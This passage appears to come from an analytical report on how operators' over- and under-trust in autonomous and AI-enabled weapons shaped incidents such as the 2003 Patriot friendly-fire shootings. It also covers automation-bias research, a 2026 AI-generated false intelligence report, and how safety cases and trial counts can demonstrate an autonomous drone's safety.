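Exhaustion, by contrast, makes operators more likely to go along with a system they doubt, because acting on doubts takes effort. A human factors engineer, whose job is to fit equipment to the people who use it, described how pleasant it is to go along with a system when you are tired and overloaded, even if you suspect it isn't perfect.

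An army major gave the clearest support for the general's view. The major said he would stop trusting a fellow commander who repeatedly failed to turn up at a rendezvous, but because he couldn't replace him, he would make contingency plans. If an autonomous vehicle let him down, he said, "it's easier to discard tech as an option".

The Defense Science Board recognised the limit of this argument in its 2016 study. It warned, in a passage Krause quotes, that forces might not adopt distrusted systems "except in extreme cases such as missions that cannot otherwise be performed". That exception could cover much of a war. For example, a crew facing a volley of missiles too fast for human gunners will probably switch on the automatic gun even if it distrusts the gun.

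Operators who distrust a weapon can also waste it while it is switched on. Lushenko points out that sceptical users may interfere with an AI system's decisions so often that they lose its benefits. The crew would still log the weapon as in use, even though they were operating it as a slow and expensive manual weapon.

### Weapons that stayed silent

Several well-known cases of unused weapons are weaker evidence for the general's claim than they first appear. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The crew had left the ship's Phalanx gun on standby, and it never fired. The US Navy's investigation blamed the captain and his watch officers for failing to recognise the threat and prepare the ship to defend itself. Iraq was at war with Iran, not the United States, and the officers did not expect an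 Iraqi attack.

On 14 July 2006, Hezbollah hit the Israeli corvette INS Hanit off Beirut with an anti-ship missile, killing four sailors. The ship's missile defences were inactive at the time. The Israeli military explained that the navy had not thought Hezbollah had such a missile.

In both cases the crew misjudged the enemy. Even sailors who trusted their defences completely would have left them off if they saw no danger. More safety evidence about the Phalanx would not have helped the Stark, though better intelligence or a stricter rule about when to activate the gun might have. A crew can also keep such a system on standby because friendly aircraft are flying nearby. That does involve distrust, but it is a specific and sensible doubt about whether the system can tell friend from foe.

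The case of the American SWORDS robots is less clear. The US Army sent three of them to Iraq in 2007. Each was a small tracked vehicle with a machine gun that a soldier aimed and fired by remote control, so it was neither autonomous nor AI-enabled. They are not known to have fired in combat. In 2008 an Army official said a gun had moved when nobody intended it to, and some reports took this to mean that the Army had withdrawn the robots from Iraq. The manufacturer denied the withdrawal and said the unintended movements had happened in testing, before the Army certified the robots as safe.

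There is no good public evidence that any soldier refused to use one of the robots. The robots may not have fired because officials and commanders were cautious, or because the three slow prototypes never met a suitable target, and either explanation is at least as good as fear among the soldiers. Commanders can limit a weapon's use without asking its operators, as they did with Patriot missile batteries in 2003 after these had shot down friendly aircraft.

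### Disuse and justified rejection

The war in Ukraine offers clearer examples of troops abandoning a weapon. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that soldiers of Ukraine's security service had stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drone in 2024 after finding that it crashed and failed to hit its targets. Anduril, an American company that builds AI-enabled weapons, has defended such failures as a normal part of developing equipment quickly. The newspaper had reported in April 2024 that small reconnaissance drones from another American firm, Skydio, coped badly with Russian electronic warfare. Skydio's chief executive admitted that its early model had not been very successful at the front.

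Trust seems to have strongly affected use here. Units saw a weapon fail, stopped trusting it and switched to something else. But the weapon was not a good one, so their rejection was justified and does not count as disuse.

Whether a unit is right to leave a weapon unused depends on how the weapon compares with the alternatives. Suppose an AI-guided drone hits its target three times in ten, and a cheaper drone with a skilled pilot hits five times in ten. The unit is right to leave the AI-guided drone in its crate. If Russian jamming then cuts the piloted drone's rate to one in ten and leaves the other unaffected, the same choice becomes disuse, even though the soldiers' opinion of the AI-guided drone may not have changed.

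Early wariness of the Predator drone may also have been justified at first and later become outdated. Anderson and colleagues admit that poor radios, a limited choice of weapons and short training could all have made ground controllers lose confidence in it at various times. Since September 2001, Predators had received less than 4% of the training time per flight hour that fighters got. A pilot told Askonas and Howard that the Predator of 2007 differed from the Reaper of 2017 as much as the first American jet fighter did from an F-16, so a controller who still held his 2007 opinion ten years later could have been wrong.

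Operators sometimes ignore good systems, with terrible results. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgement. This was disuse of a computer's information rather than of a weapon, since the crew still fired the missiles.

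A commander needs to know whether the weapon his troops reject actually works, because the remedies differ. He should send a drone that crashes back to the engineers, but if his troops reject one that works, he should show them that it works or find out whether they object to it for some other reason. He cannot tell which problem he has from a low rate of use. If he assumes that his troops are just prejudiced, he may order them to rely on a weapon that will get them killed.

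### Where distrust makes a difference

The evidence supports a moderate link between trust and use, which depends heavily on how much choice the operator has. Units are most likely to leave a distrusted weapon unused when they can choose their own equipment, have an acceptable alternative and can see failures for themselves. Ukrainian drone teams often meet all three conditions. They launch many drones, see on a screen whether most of them hit or miss, and can switch to another model within days.

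The link between distrust and disuse is much weaker for a missile-defence gun on a warship. The captain decides when to activate it, the sailors follow orders, and there may be nothing else on board that can stop a missile in its last few seconds of flight. The crew also rarely see it fire at a real threat, so they have little experience on which to base trust or distrust. Even if the gun had recently injured one of them, they would probably still switch it on during an attack. Their distrust would be more likely to show on quiet days, when a nervous captain might keep the gun on standby for longer than he should.

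None of these studies measured operators' trust in a real weapon and then tracked whether the same people used it in combat. Armed forces are better placed than academics to do this. They could ask crews how much they trust a system before a deployment, then log each time someone switches it off or overrides it, and why. An entry reading "friendly aircraft nearby" would mean something quite different from one reading "fired without command last week".

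## What happens when operators trust a weapon too much?

A crew that never overrides its weapon may have good reason to rely on it, or may have stopped checking it. During the invasion of Iraq in the spring of 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The Army had trained the batteries' crews to believe what the system showed them, and too little checking contributed to the deaths.

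The Patriot is a ground-based missile system for shooting down aircraft and other missiles. Its radar tracks objects, and its computer classifies them by rules that engineers wrote in advance. In semi-automatic mode, the system cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so it counts as an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, although it doesn't learn from data as modern AI does. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes both modes. Hawley is a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years and studied the shootings for the Army.

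### The Tornado

The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado, one of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 2.48 am local time on 23 March, the pilot had just begun his descent and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft, killing him and his navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF Board of Inquiry.

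The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The symbol on their screen meant that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the object an electronic challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

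The computer identified hostile missiles by features such as their flight path and the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground crew had tested the equipment before take-off and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times, but the board found no firm evidence that the IFF answered any challenge during the mission. The missile battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

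The board described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that the crew were isolated, not that the weapon chose its own targets. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the aircraft around them.

The board also examined the crew's training. The Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If this crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. The crew were fully trained, but their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms.

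Firing doctrine and training were only one of the eight contributory factors the board listed. A working IFF would have saved the Tornado no matter how much the crew trusted their screen. But once the IFF had failed and the computer had made its mistake, the crew could have prevented the shot only by doubting the computer, which their training had discouraged.

### The F/A-18

Two days after the loss of the Tornado, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery's radar, according to an article from The Register in the AI Incident Database. He had learned that the radar was targeting him and assumed it was Iraqi. Nobody was hurt.

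Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old US Navy pilot, wrote in his last email home that American Patriot missiles were one of his main concerns, UPI (2003) reported. On 2 April a Patriot shot down his F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq, as he returned from a mission.

By then commanders had added a safeguard: they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Hawley writes that they seem to have wanted a "second look" before anything fired. On 2 April electromagnetic interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found White's aircraft.

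US Central Command published a somewhat different version, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the fighting, also mistook the aircraft for a missile and decided that the battery itself was a target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

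The two versions differ on whether anyone gave an order to fire and on who, if anyone, was to blame. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Central Command's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. Both statements could be true if senior officers rejected the board's advice. Neither account gives the number of seconds the crews had.

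In either version, several trained people believed in a missile that did not exist. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two batteries with the same kind of radar and software may well produce the same error.

### How the crews came to trust the system

Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are easier to make. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode.

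That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because such engagements are too fast and complex for people to control directly. Hawley argues that the Army congratulated itself, became complacent and trusted the automatic mode too much. Stories of near misses with friendly aircraft did not change this. Over the following years, the Army reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley had warned against this in a 1992 paper, and he says an Army investigator later told him he had predicted everything that went wrong.

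Hawley lost the dispute he describes and was later proved right, so his account might overstate how clear the warning was. But a separate review of the Patriot's performance by the Defense Science Board (2005) reached a similar conclusion about the crews. It found that the system's operation was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That would have suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a war in which nearly everything in the air was friendly.

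Some operators in the batteries were less trusting. The Register's article quotes a CBS report, based on a journalist's time embedded with a Patriot unit, that likened the false targets on the screens to bad science fiction and described operators wondering whether what they saw was real. These operators had reason to doubt the system but few ways to resolve that doubt in a minute. After the shootings, the general in charge of air defence training at Fort Bliss asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very bad at watching a machine for long periods and then stepping in at the right moment, and that it is unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably.

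*Machine Failing* (2024) instead traces several military accidents, including the Patriot shootings, to flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software. Another of its cases is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. Both explanations can be true, since crews can trust a badly designed system too much. Hawley himself complains that the Pentagon usually evaluates a system seriously only when it is too late to change the design. But if officials blame every such accident on operators' excessive trust, they may retrain the crew without fixing the software.

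### What changed, and whether confidence returned

After the second shooting, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask for permission, so the decision effectively took the Patriot out of the war. The batteries did not fire again during the invasion, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

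The RAF Board made 12 recommendations, including more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between airspace planners and those who run operations. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should work for every type of failure. The Defense Science Board wanted the Americans to fix their encrypted IFF, which had also performed poorly in many exercises, and to set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also called for changes to the Patriot's software, displays and training to give operators more control.

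By December 2004 the Army had added satellite radios to give battalions a better link to headquarters, and had improved the software that identifies objects, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*. Hawley adds that the Army involved more people in the decision to fire, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught trainees to question the computer's classification. He thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system is sometimes wrong.

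But in 2017 he still considered the training too short. The Army was also moving operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of new software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script.

Confidence seems to have recovered unevenly. The Army kept the Patriot, went on improving it and publicly praised its record. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that many allied pilots had thought the Patriot more dangerous to them than any Iraqi anti-aircraft missile. Fourteen years later, the Air Force still decided whether a Patriot could fire and had not given crews back the freedom they had at the start of the war. This might reflect ordinary caution in shared airspace as well as distrust, and nobody seems to have surveyed pilots before and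 after the repairs.

### Why rare threats make alarms misleading

The crews' trust was mistaken partly because even a very accurate system can produce many false alarms if real threats are rare. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties (single flights by one aircraft) and nine Patriot engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles during the 30-day campaign.

Suppose that the system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every 10,000 sorties. This error rate is an assumption for the sake of the example, not a measurement. Suppose also that it detects all nine real missiles. The expected number of false alarms is

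41,000 × 1/10,000 = 4.1

and the share of all alarms that are false is

4.1 / (4.1 + 9) ≈ 0.31

The system classifies 99.99% of friendly flights correctly, yet nearly a third of its missile alarms are false. An operator who hears "99.99% accurate" and concludes that an alarm is almost certainly real has confused the share of friendly flights that trigger an alarm with the share of alarms that friendly flights trigger.

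The answer depends heavily on the assumed rate:

| Assumed errors | Expected false alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 sorties | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 sorties | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 sorties | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |

The actual shootings fall within this range. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of them (18%) against friendly aircraft. Those two mistakes amount to about one for every 20,000 sorties. False alarms may have been more common, since crews would not necessarily have fired at every one.

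The same system would look far better on a training range. If an exercise included nine missiles and only 90 friendly flights, the assumed error rate would produce 0.009 false alarms on average, so about one alarm in 1,000 would be false. A crew trained there would be right to believe nearly every alarm, but the same crew using the same software would be badly wrong to trust the alarms that much in Iraq.

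The example is simpler than the real war. A single flight could pass several of the 60 Patriot fire units, and the Defense Science Board thought units might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Interference can also create a false track where there is no aircraft, as Hawley thinks happened on 2 April, and the number of such errors doesn't necessarily rise with the number of flights. The example also combines different kinds of alarm. The Tornado set off an anti-radiation missile warning, and if Iraq fired no such missiles, every warning of that kind was false.

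Even with a one-in-three chance of error, an officer with no way to learn more could reasonably shoot at something that is probably a ballistic missile, because a missile might kill hundreds of people. A further check can change those odds. If it caught nine false alarms in ten and never dismissed a real missile, the share of alarms that are false in the example would fall from 31% to about 4%. But the check has to be independent of whatever caused the alarm, so looking again at the same symbol on the same screen adds almost no information.

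### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or to favor it over other evidence. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on the machine's bad advice, as the Patriot crews did, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest experiment on this in a military setting, surveyed 9,000 civilian adults in the United States, Britain, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, China and Russia. Participants did the aircraft identification task that Kahn later gave to the West Point cadets. Horowitz and Kahn made the advice right or wrong at random, so they could see whether people followed it when they shouldn't.

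Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among people with the most knowledge and experience. The two researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course on AI could make some of them worse at using it.

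The later West Point study looked separately at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's shape against a guide. Even then, young civilians followed wrong advice from the AI in 9% of trials. Kahn and colleagues found that the cadets were less prone to this and more sceptical of AI in general. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians clearly leaned towards agreeing.

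Military education may explain the difference, but the study can't prove it. The cadets were also more skilled at the task, and the researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022 but the cadets in 2025. Many people first encountered AI chatbots between those years.

The participants had an advantage over the Patriot crews because they could see the aircraft. The crews saw a symbol that the computer had already labelled, so they could not have formed their own opinion from the same evidence. A force that wants its operators to check the machine has to give them something to check it against, such as a radio link to someone with a different radar.

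More reliable automation may make overtrust worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors from overtrust when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. People stop checking a system that is nearly always right, so they are less prepared when it is wrong. A successful safety programme could therefore reduce a weapon's failures but make the remaining ones harder to catch.

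### How the Army ran Patriot and the Navy ran Aegis

An organisation's habits also affect how much its people trust a machine. In the CSET report *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compared the Army's Patriot with Aegis, the radar and missile system that US Navy ships use against similar threats. They concluded that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that their doctrine, training, operating procedures and certification can each introduce automation bias.

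The design of the controls also matters. Hawley describes the Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement. An Aegis captain can set in advance how much the system may do by itself against each kind of threat, for example by giving it more freedom against fast missiles from a hostile coast than against slower objects near an air route. Officers therefore have to think before an attack about when to trust the system.

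CSET found that efforts to reduce automation bias can succeed, but that accidents remain possible even with good organisation. In a separate study of airliners, it found that the design of the controls contributes to the bias even among highly trained pilots.

On 22 December 2024, a month after CSET published the comparison, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea. Its crew had mistaken them for anti-ship missiles launched by the Houthis in Yemen, according to a Business Insider account of the Navy's inquiry carried by Ubirata Online. The ship shot down one aircraft, nearly hit the other, and targeted a third without firing. Both aviators in the downed aircraft ejected safely, Fabey reported at the time in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

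The shooting weakens any simple claim that the Navy had solved the Army's problem. But a mistaken identification alone is not evidence of automation bias, since people also misjudge things unaided. In 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes, another Aegis cruiser, shot down an airliner after rejecting their computer's correct identification. If the Navy had responded by teaching its crews always to believe the computer, it would have made the same mistake as the Army did with Patriot.

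### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had written with AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The AI was a chatbot used for intelligence work and did not control a weapon.

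The analyst worked for a special operations command and asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot's answer combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst did not notice the error. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format and sent the report up the chain of command.

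Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued on its way. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war".

The story rests on four unnamed sources. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* notes that CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Neither the Pentagon nor the special operations command in the Pacific, where the intelligence on the manifest originated, answered requests for comment.

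The analyst and the commanders seem to have misplaced their trust in different ways. The analyst accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it well enough, which is automation bias. The commanders trusted a document that looked like any other intelligence report, and nothing suggests they knew a chatbot had helped to write it. If they didn't know, they could not adjust their trust in the chatbot. A label stating which parts came from AI might have prompted the closer look before the aircraft took off.

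The officials also had time, which the Patriot crew lacked. A cargo ship takes days to cross a sea, so somebody could go back to the original intelligence. The claim was also unusual. Very few cargo ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, so even a fairly reliable tool is quite likely to be wrong when it reports such a cargo.

No public evidence shows that the Pentagon changed its procedures afterwards. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the forces have no common rules for catching them. Some said that younger analysts in particular are used to these tools and more likely to trust them without enough questioning, according to *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, Știrile ProTV's Romanian account of the CNN story. Older officials also complained that AI had increased pressure on analysts to produce intelligence quickly. Chinese analysts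 used the episode to argue for US-China cooperation on AI safety, Feng (2026) reported in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, published by the state-run Global Times.

### Why more trust is the wrong aim

The Patriot crews had the trust Copinger-Symes was asking for, and they used the weapon as the Army had taught them. Their confidence came from an earlier war and from training that did not resemble the conditions in Iraq. Increasing their trust would have made the shootings more likely.

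Teaching crews to distrust the system would not have been a solution either. Hawley supports automatic operation against a mass missile attack, in which operators who insisted on checking each shot could be overwhelmed. The same crew may need to let the system fire automatically when 50 missiles are approaching and to question it when a single track appears among hundreds of friendly aircraft. Calibrated trust has to change with the situation, and Hawley says crews have to build it gradually, from experience of where the system works and fails.

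Calibrating an operator's trust can only help so much when the operator has a minute to decide. Even a well-informed operator may be tired and may have no second source of information. Good judgement is therefore a weak safeguard on its own, and commanders also have to reduce the risk beforehand by choosing the operating mode, narrowing the criteria for a threat and keeping the battery in contact with headquarters.

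The Patriot case supports the general on one point. The Air Force responded to the shootings by taking away the crews' authority to fire, and if Iraq had launched more missiles, the batteries might not have been able to stop them. Too much trust had led to accidents, which then made a useful weapon nearly unusable. A commander who worries about disuse therefore has a practical reason to worry about over-trust too.

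A commander could test for both too much and too little trust in the same exercise by mixing false alarms with real ones, in roughly the proportions he expects in war. A crew that fires at everything trusts the system too much, and a crew that lets real missiles through may trust it too little. Only asking crews whether they have confidence in the weapon could mislead him, because a crew that trusts it too much may give the most reassuring answer.

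## What does it take to show that an autonomous weapon is safe?

Operators can match their trust to a weapon's performance only if someone has tested how well it performs. Suppose the British Army wants a small autonomous attack drone that searches an area for up to 40 minutes, recognises armoured vehicles and dives onto one without anyone approving the attack. A soldier chooses the search area, launches the drone and can call it off by radio. The drone is also AI-enabled, because it recognises vehicles with an image model, which is software trained on thousands of labelled pictures.

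Before the Army issues this drone to its troops, it needs to know three things:

- whether the drone is safe for its own side, including the soldier who launches it
- whether it hits what it should and leaves everything else alone
- whether its use is lawful

People may call an autonomous weapon "safe" because it doesn't endanger its own crew, because it identifies targets correctly, or because its use is lawful. A weapon can meet one of these standards and fail another. A drone that never injures its crew may still mistake a combine harvester for a tank. A commander could send a drone that recognises tanks perfectly to attack one parked beside a full hospital, which would be unlawful if the expected civilian deaths were excessive compared with the military gain. A drone whose battery catches fire in the truck endangers its crew, but using it may still be lawful.

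### Concept and hazard analysis

The Army's duties begin as soon as somebody proposes using AI. Since November 2024, British defence projects have had to follow JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's rulebook *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The project team first assesses the ethical risks, which determine how senior the person approving the drone must be. If the risk is high, the team should also record why it wants AI instead of existing technology, such as a missile that a soldier steers by hand, which might do the same job without the errors of an image model.

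The team then defines the conditions in which the drone has to work, which engineers call its operational design domain. For this drone, the domain might be open country in daylight, without snow, at heights of 100 to 300 metres, against a list of 20 vehicle types. The safety evidence will apply only under these conditions.

Next comes the hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong, what harm would follow and how to prevent it. The Ministry of Defence requires them to include hazards that the AI introduces, such as faulty training data. For the drone, the list might include these:

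| Hazard | Possible cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The warhead explodes near the crew | The drone arms itself too early | A switch that arms the warhead only after 500 metres of flight |
| The drone attacks a school bus | The training pictures included few buses | More pictures of buses, and a stricter threshold for attacking |
| The soldier cannot call it off | The enemy jams the radio | The drone gives up its attack when it loses contact |
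| It searches the wrong area | A tired soldier enters the wrong coordinates | A map that the soldier must check before launch |

Some remedies make the drone less useful. With a stricter threshold, it will attack fewer buses but miss more tanks. If it aborts its attack whenever it loses contact, an enemy can stop it with a jammer. Engineers can describe these trade-offs, but the risk owner, the official or officer responsible for the remaining risk, has to decide which to accept.

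### The safety case

The hazard analysis feeds into the safety case, which starts with a broad claim, such as "trained crews can use this drone with acceptable safety against armoured vehicles in open country by day". Its writers then break the claim into smaller ones that somebody can check:

- The warhead cannot arm within 500 metres of the launch point. The evidence is circuit diagrams and bench tests of the arming switch.
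- The drone stays inside its search area. The evidence is flight records, including flights with the satellite navigation jammed.
- The drone attacks fewer than one in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles it meets. The evidence is flight trials and tests on recorded video.
- A soldier can stop an attack in time. The evidence is trials with ordinary crews.

Showing that a weapon is safe takes both evidence and an explanation of why that evidence supports the claim. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn that claims and evidence without a sound argument between them only look like assurance. For example, if the developers tested the image model on 100,000 sharp pictures from a helicopter's camera, the results could be accurate and still support no claim about a drone that carries a cheaper camera and shakes in the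 wind.

With ordinary software, an engineer can trace each requirement to the lines of code that meet it, and another engineer can check that they do. No line of code in a trained image model corresponds to "do not attack buses". The Ministry of Defence acknowledges that this tracing often fails for machine learning, which makes it hard to be sure that the software meets its requirements. The safety case therefore has to rely more on tests. In some applications the uncertainty will be too great, and the ministry forbids AI in those.

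Somebody must also decide what "acceptable" means. The ministry lets a team argue that the AI is no riskier than the person or equipment it replaces, but the Army may never have measured how often soldiers with hand-guided missiles hit the wrong vehicle. Even if the average error rates were equal, different people could be hurt, for example if the drone mistakenly hit fewer lorries but more ambulances.

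The manufacturer holds much of the evidence, so the ministry needs its cooperation. In *AI and Defence*, the lawyer Whittaker describes a handbook published by the Defence AI Centre, a body within the ministry, with templates for "model cards" and "system cards". A model card is a short record of a model's purpose, performance and limits, while a system card covers the whole system and its surroundings. The manufacturer's engineers and the ministry's project team can write the safety case together, but the risk owner has to judge whether its evidence is good enough.

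### How many trials are enough?

Some claims in the safety case contain a number, and the Army has to run enough trials to support it. Suppose it wants to show that the drone attacks something it shouldn't in fewer than one flight in 100. If the chance of a failure on each flight is p, and one flight's result does not affect another's, the chance of n flights without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The Army wants n to be so large that a drone with a failure rate of p would have only a 5% chance of getting through:

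(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The top of this fraction is about −3 and, when p is small, the bottom is about −p, so n is about 3/p. Engineers sometimes call this approximation the rule of three. For p = 0.01 the exact answer is 298.07, so the Army needs 299 flights without a failure.

A single failure raises the number considerably, even if the Army planned from the start to allow for one:

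| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

At ten flights a day, 299 flights take about a month and 2,995 take ten months.

The 95% means that a drone with a failure rate of one in 100 would pass this test only one time in 20. It does not mean that the drone has a 95% chance of being good enough.

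A drone that only just meets the requirement will almost certainly fail the test, and even a safer one can fail. If a drone's true failure rate is one in 200, half the allowed rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 flights without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about one in 2,800.

The Army also has to choose the right thing to count. Suppose the drone passes 200 civilian vehicles on a typical flight and wrongly attacks one in 1,000. That may sound accurate, but the chance of at least one wrongful attack on each flight would be

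1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

For this to fall to 1%, the drone could make no more than about one mistake per 20,000 vehicles, and the Army would need about 60,000 encounters without a mistake to show it. Nobody will stage that many in a field, so the team would have to use recorded video and simulation, which are cheap but less realistic. It also couldn't count each frame as a separate trial, because 1,000 frames of the same lorry are closer to one trial than to 1,000.

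Showing that the weapon is safe for its crew requires a different approach. Even 299 launches without an early explosion would show only that the rate is below one in 100, and soldiers would expect a much lower rate from a weapon they hold. To show a rate below one in a million by launching drones, the Army would need about three million launches. Engineers can instead put two separate barriers between the warhead and an early explosion. If each barrier fails once in 1,000 launches, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million launches. About 3,000 bench tests of each barrier could support that claim. But the calculation does not hold if one fault, such as a surge from the battery, can defeat both barriers at once.

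### Trials in one place and war in another

The arithmetic applies only if the trials resemble the flights that follow. Suppose 290 of the Army's 299 successful flights took place in clear weather and nine in fog. Nine successes in fog rule out only a failure rate above 28%:

1 − 0.05^(1/9) ≈ 0.28

The Army could truthfully report 299 flights without a failure and still know very little about how the weapon performs in fog, in snow, in a country where farmers drive old military lorries, or in any other condition that the trials barely covered.

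Enemies make this worse because, unlike the weather, they can deliberately create conditions that confuse the drone. An enemy who discovers that a certain paint pattern makes the drone mistake a tank for a bus will paint every tank that way. A failure that occurred once in 300 trials could then occur on every flight. The trials therefore need people who try to fool the drone, as well as a representative sample of roads and weather.

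The Ministry of Defence requires tests across the whole operational design domain, including its edges and realistic rare cases. Teams must also show that the AI behaves safely outside the domain. For the drone, this might mean that it breaks off when falling snow blocks the camera's view. The ministry wants a separate team to verify the model, preferably with data collected separately from the developers' training pictures. A good score on the developers' own tests proves little if they have tuned the model until it passes them.

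A software update creates a similar problem. Suppose the Army retrains the image model to recognise a new enemy vehicle. Training adjusts many of the model's internal values at once, so the drone may learn to recognise the new vehicle but get worse at recognising buses. The 299 flights tested only the old version. If the Army flies the new one 30 times without a failure, those flights alone can rule out only failure rates above about one in ten.

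The Army can keep some of the old evidence. If the update changes only how the drone reports its battery level, engineers can argue that the image model's test results still hold because the model hasn't changed. That argument is much weaker when the image model has changed. British teams have to test both new and existing behaviour after an update. They can replay old video through the new model overnight, but this doesn't recreate a gust of wind or a crew's mistake.

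American rules have moved towards frequent software updates with automatic checks. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 ties operational evaluation to the automated systems developers use to release software, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. It also requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

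### Testing the crew with the drone

The safety case for the drone depends on a soldier being able to stop an attack in time. To check this, the Army has to test the soldier and the drone together. For example, it could keep 40 ordinary soldiers awake for a night, then have each one supervise several flights from a cramped vehicle, including some in which the drone starts to dive at a tractor. If the dive lasts eight seconds and half the soldiers need ten to notice and react, those soldiers would abort too late, and the safety case should not rely on the abort button.

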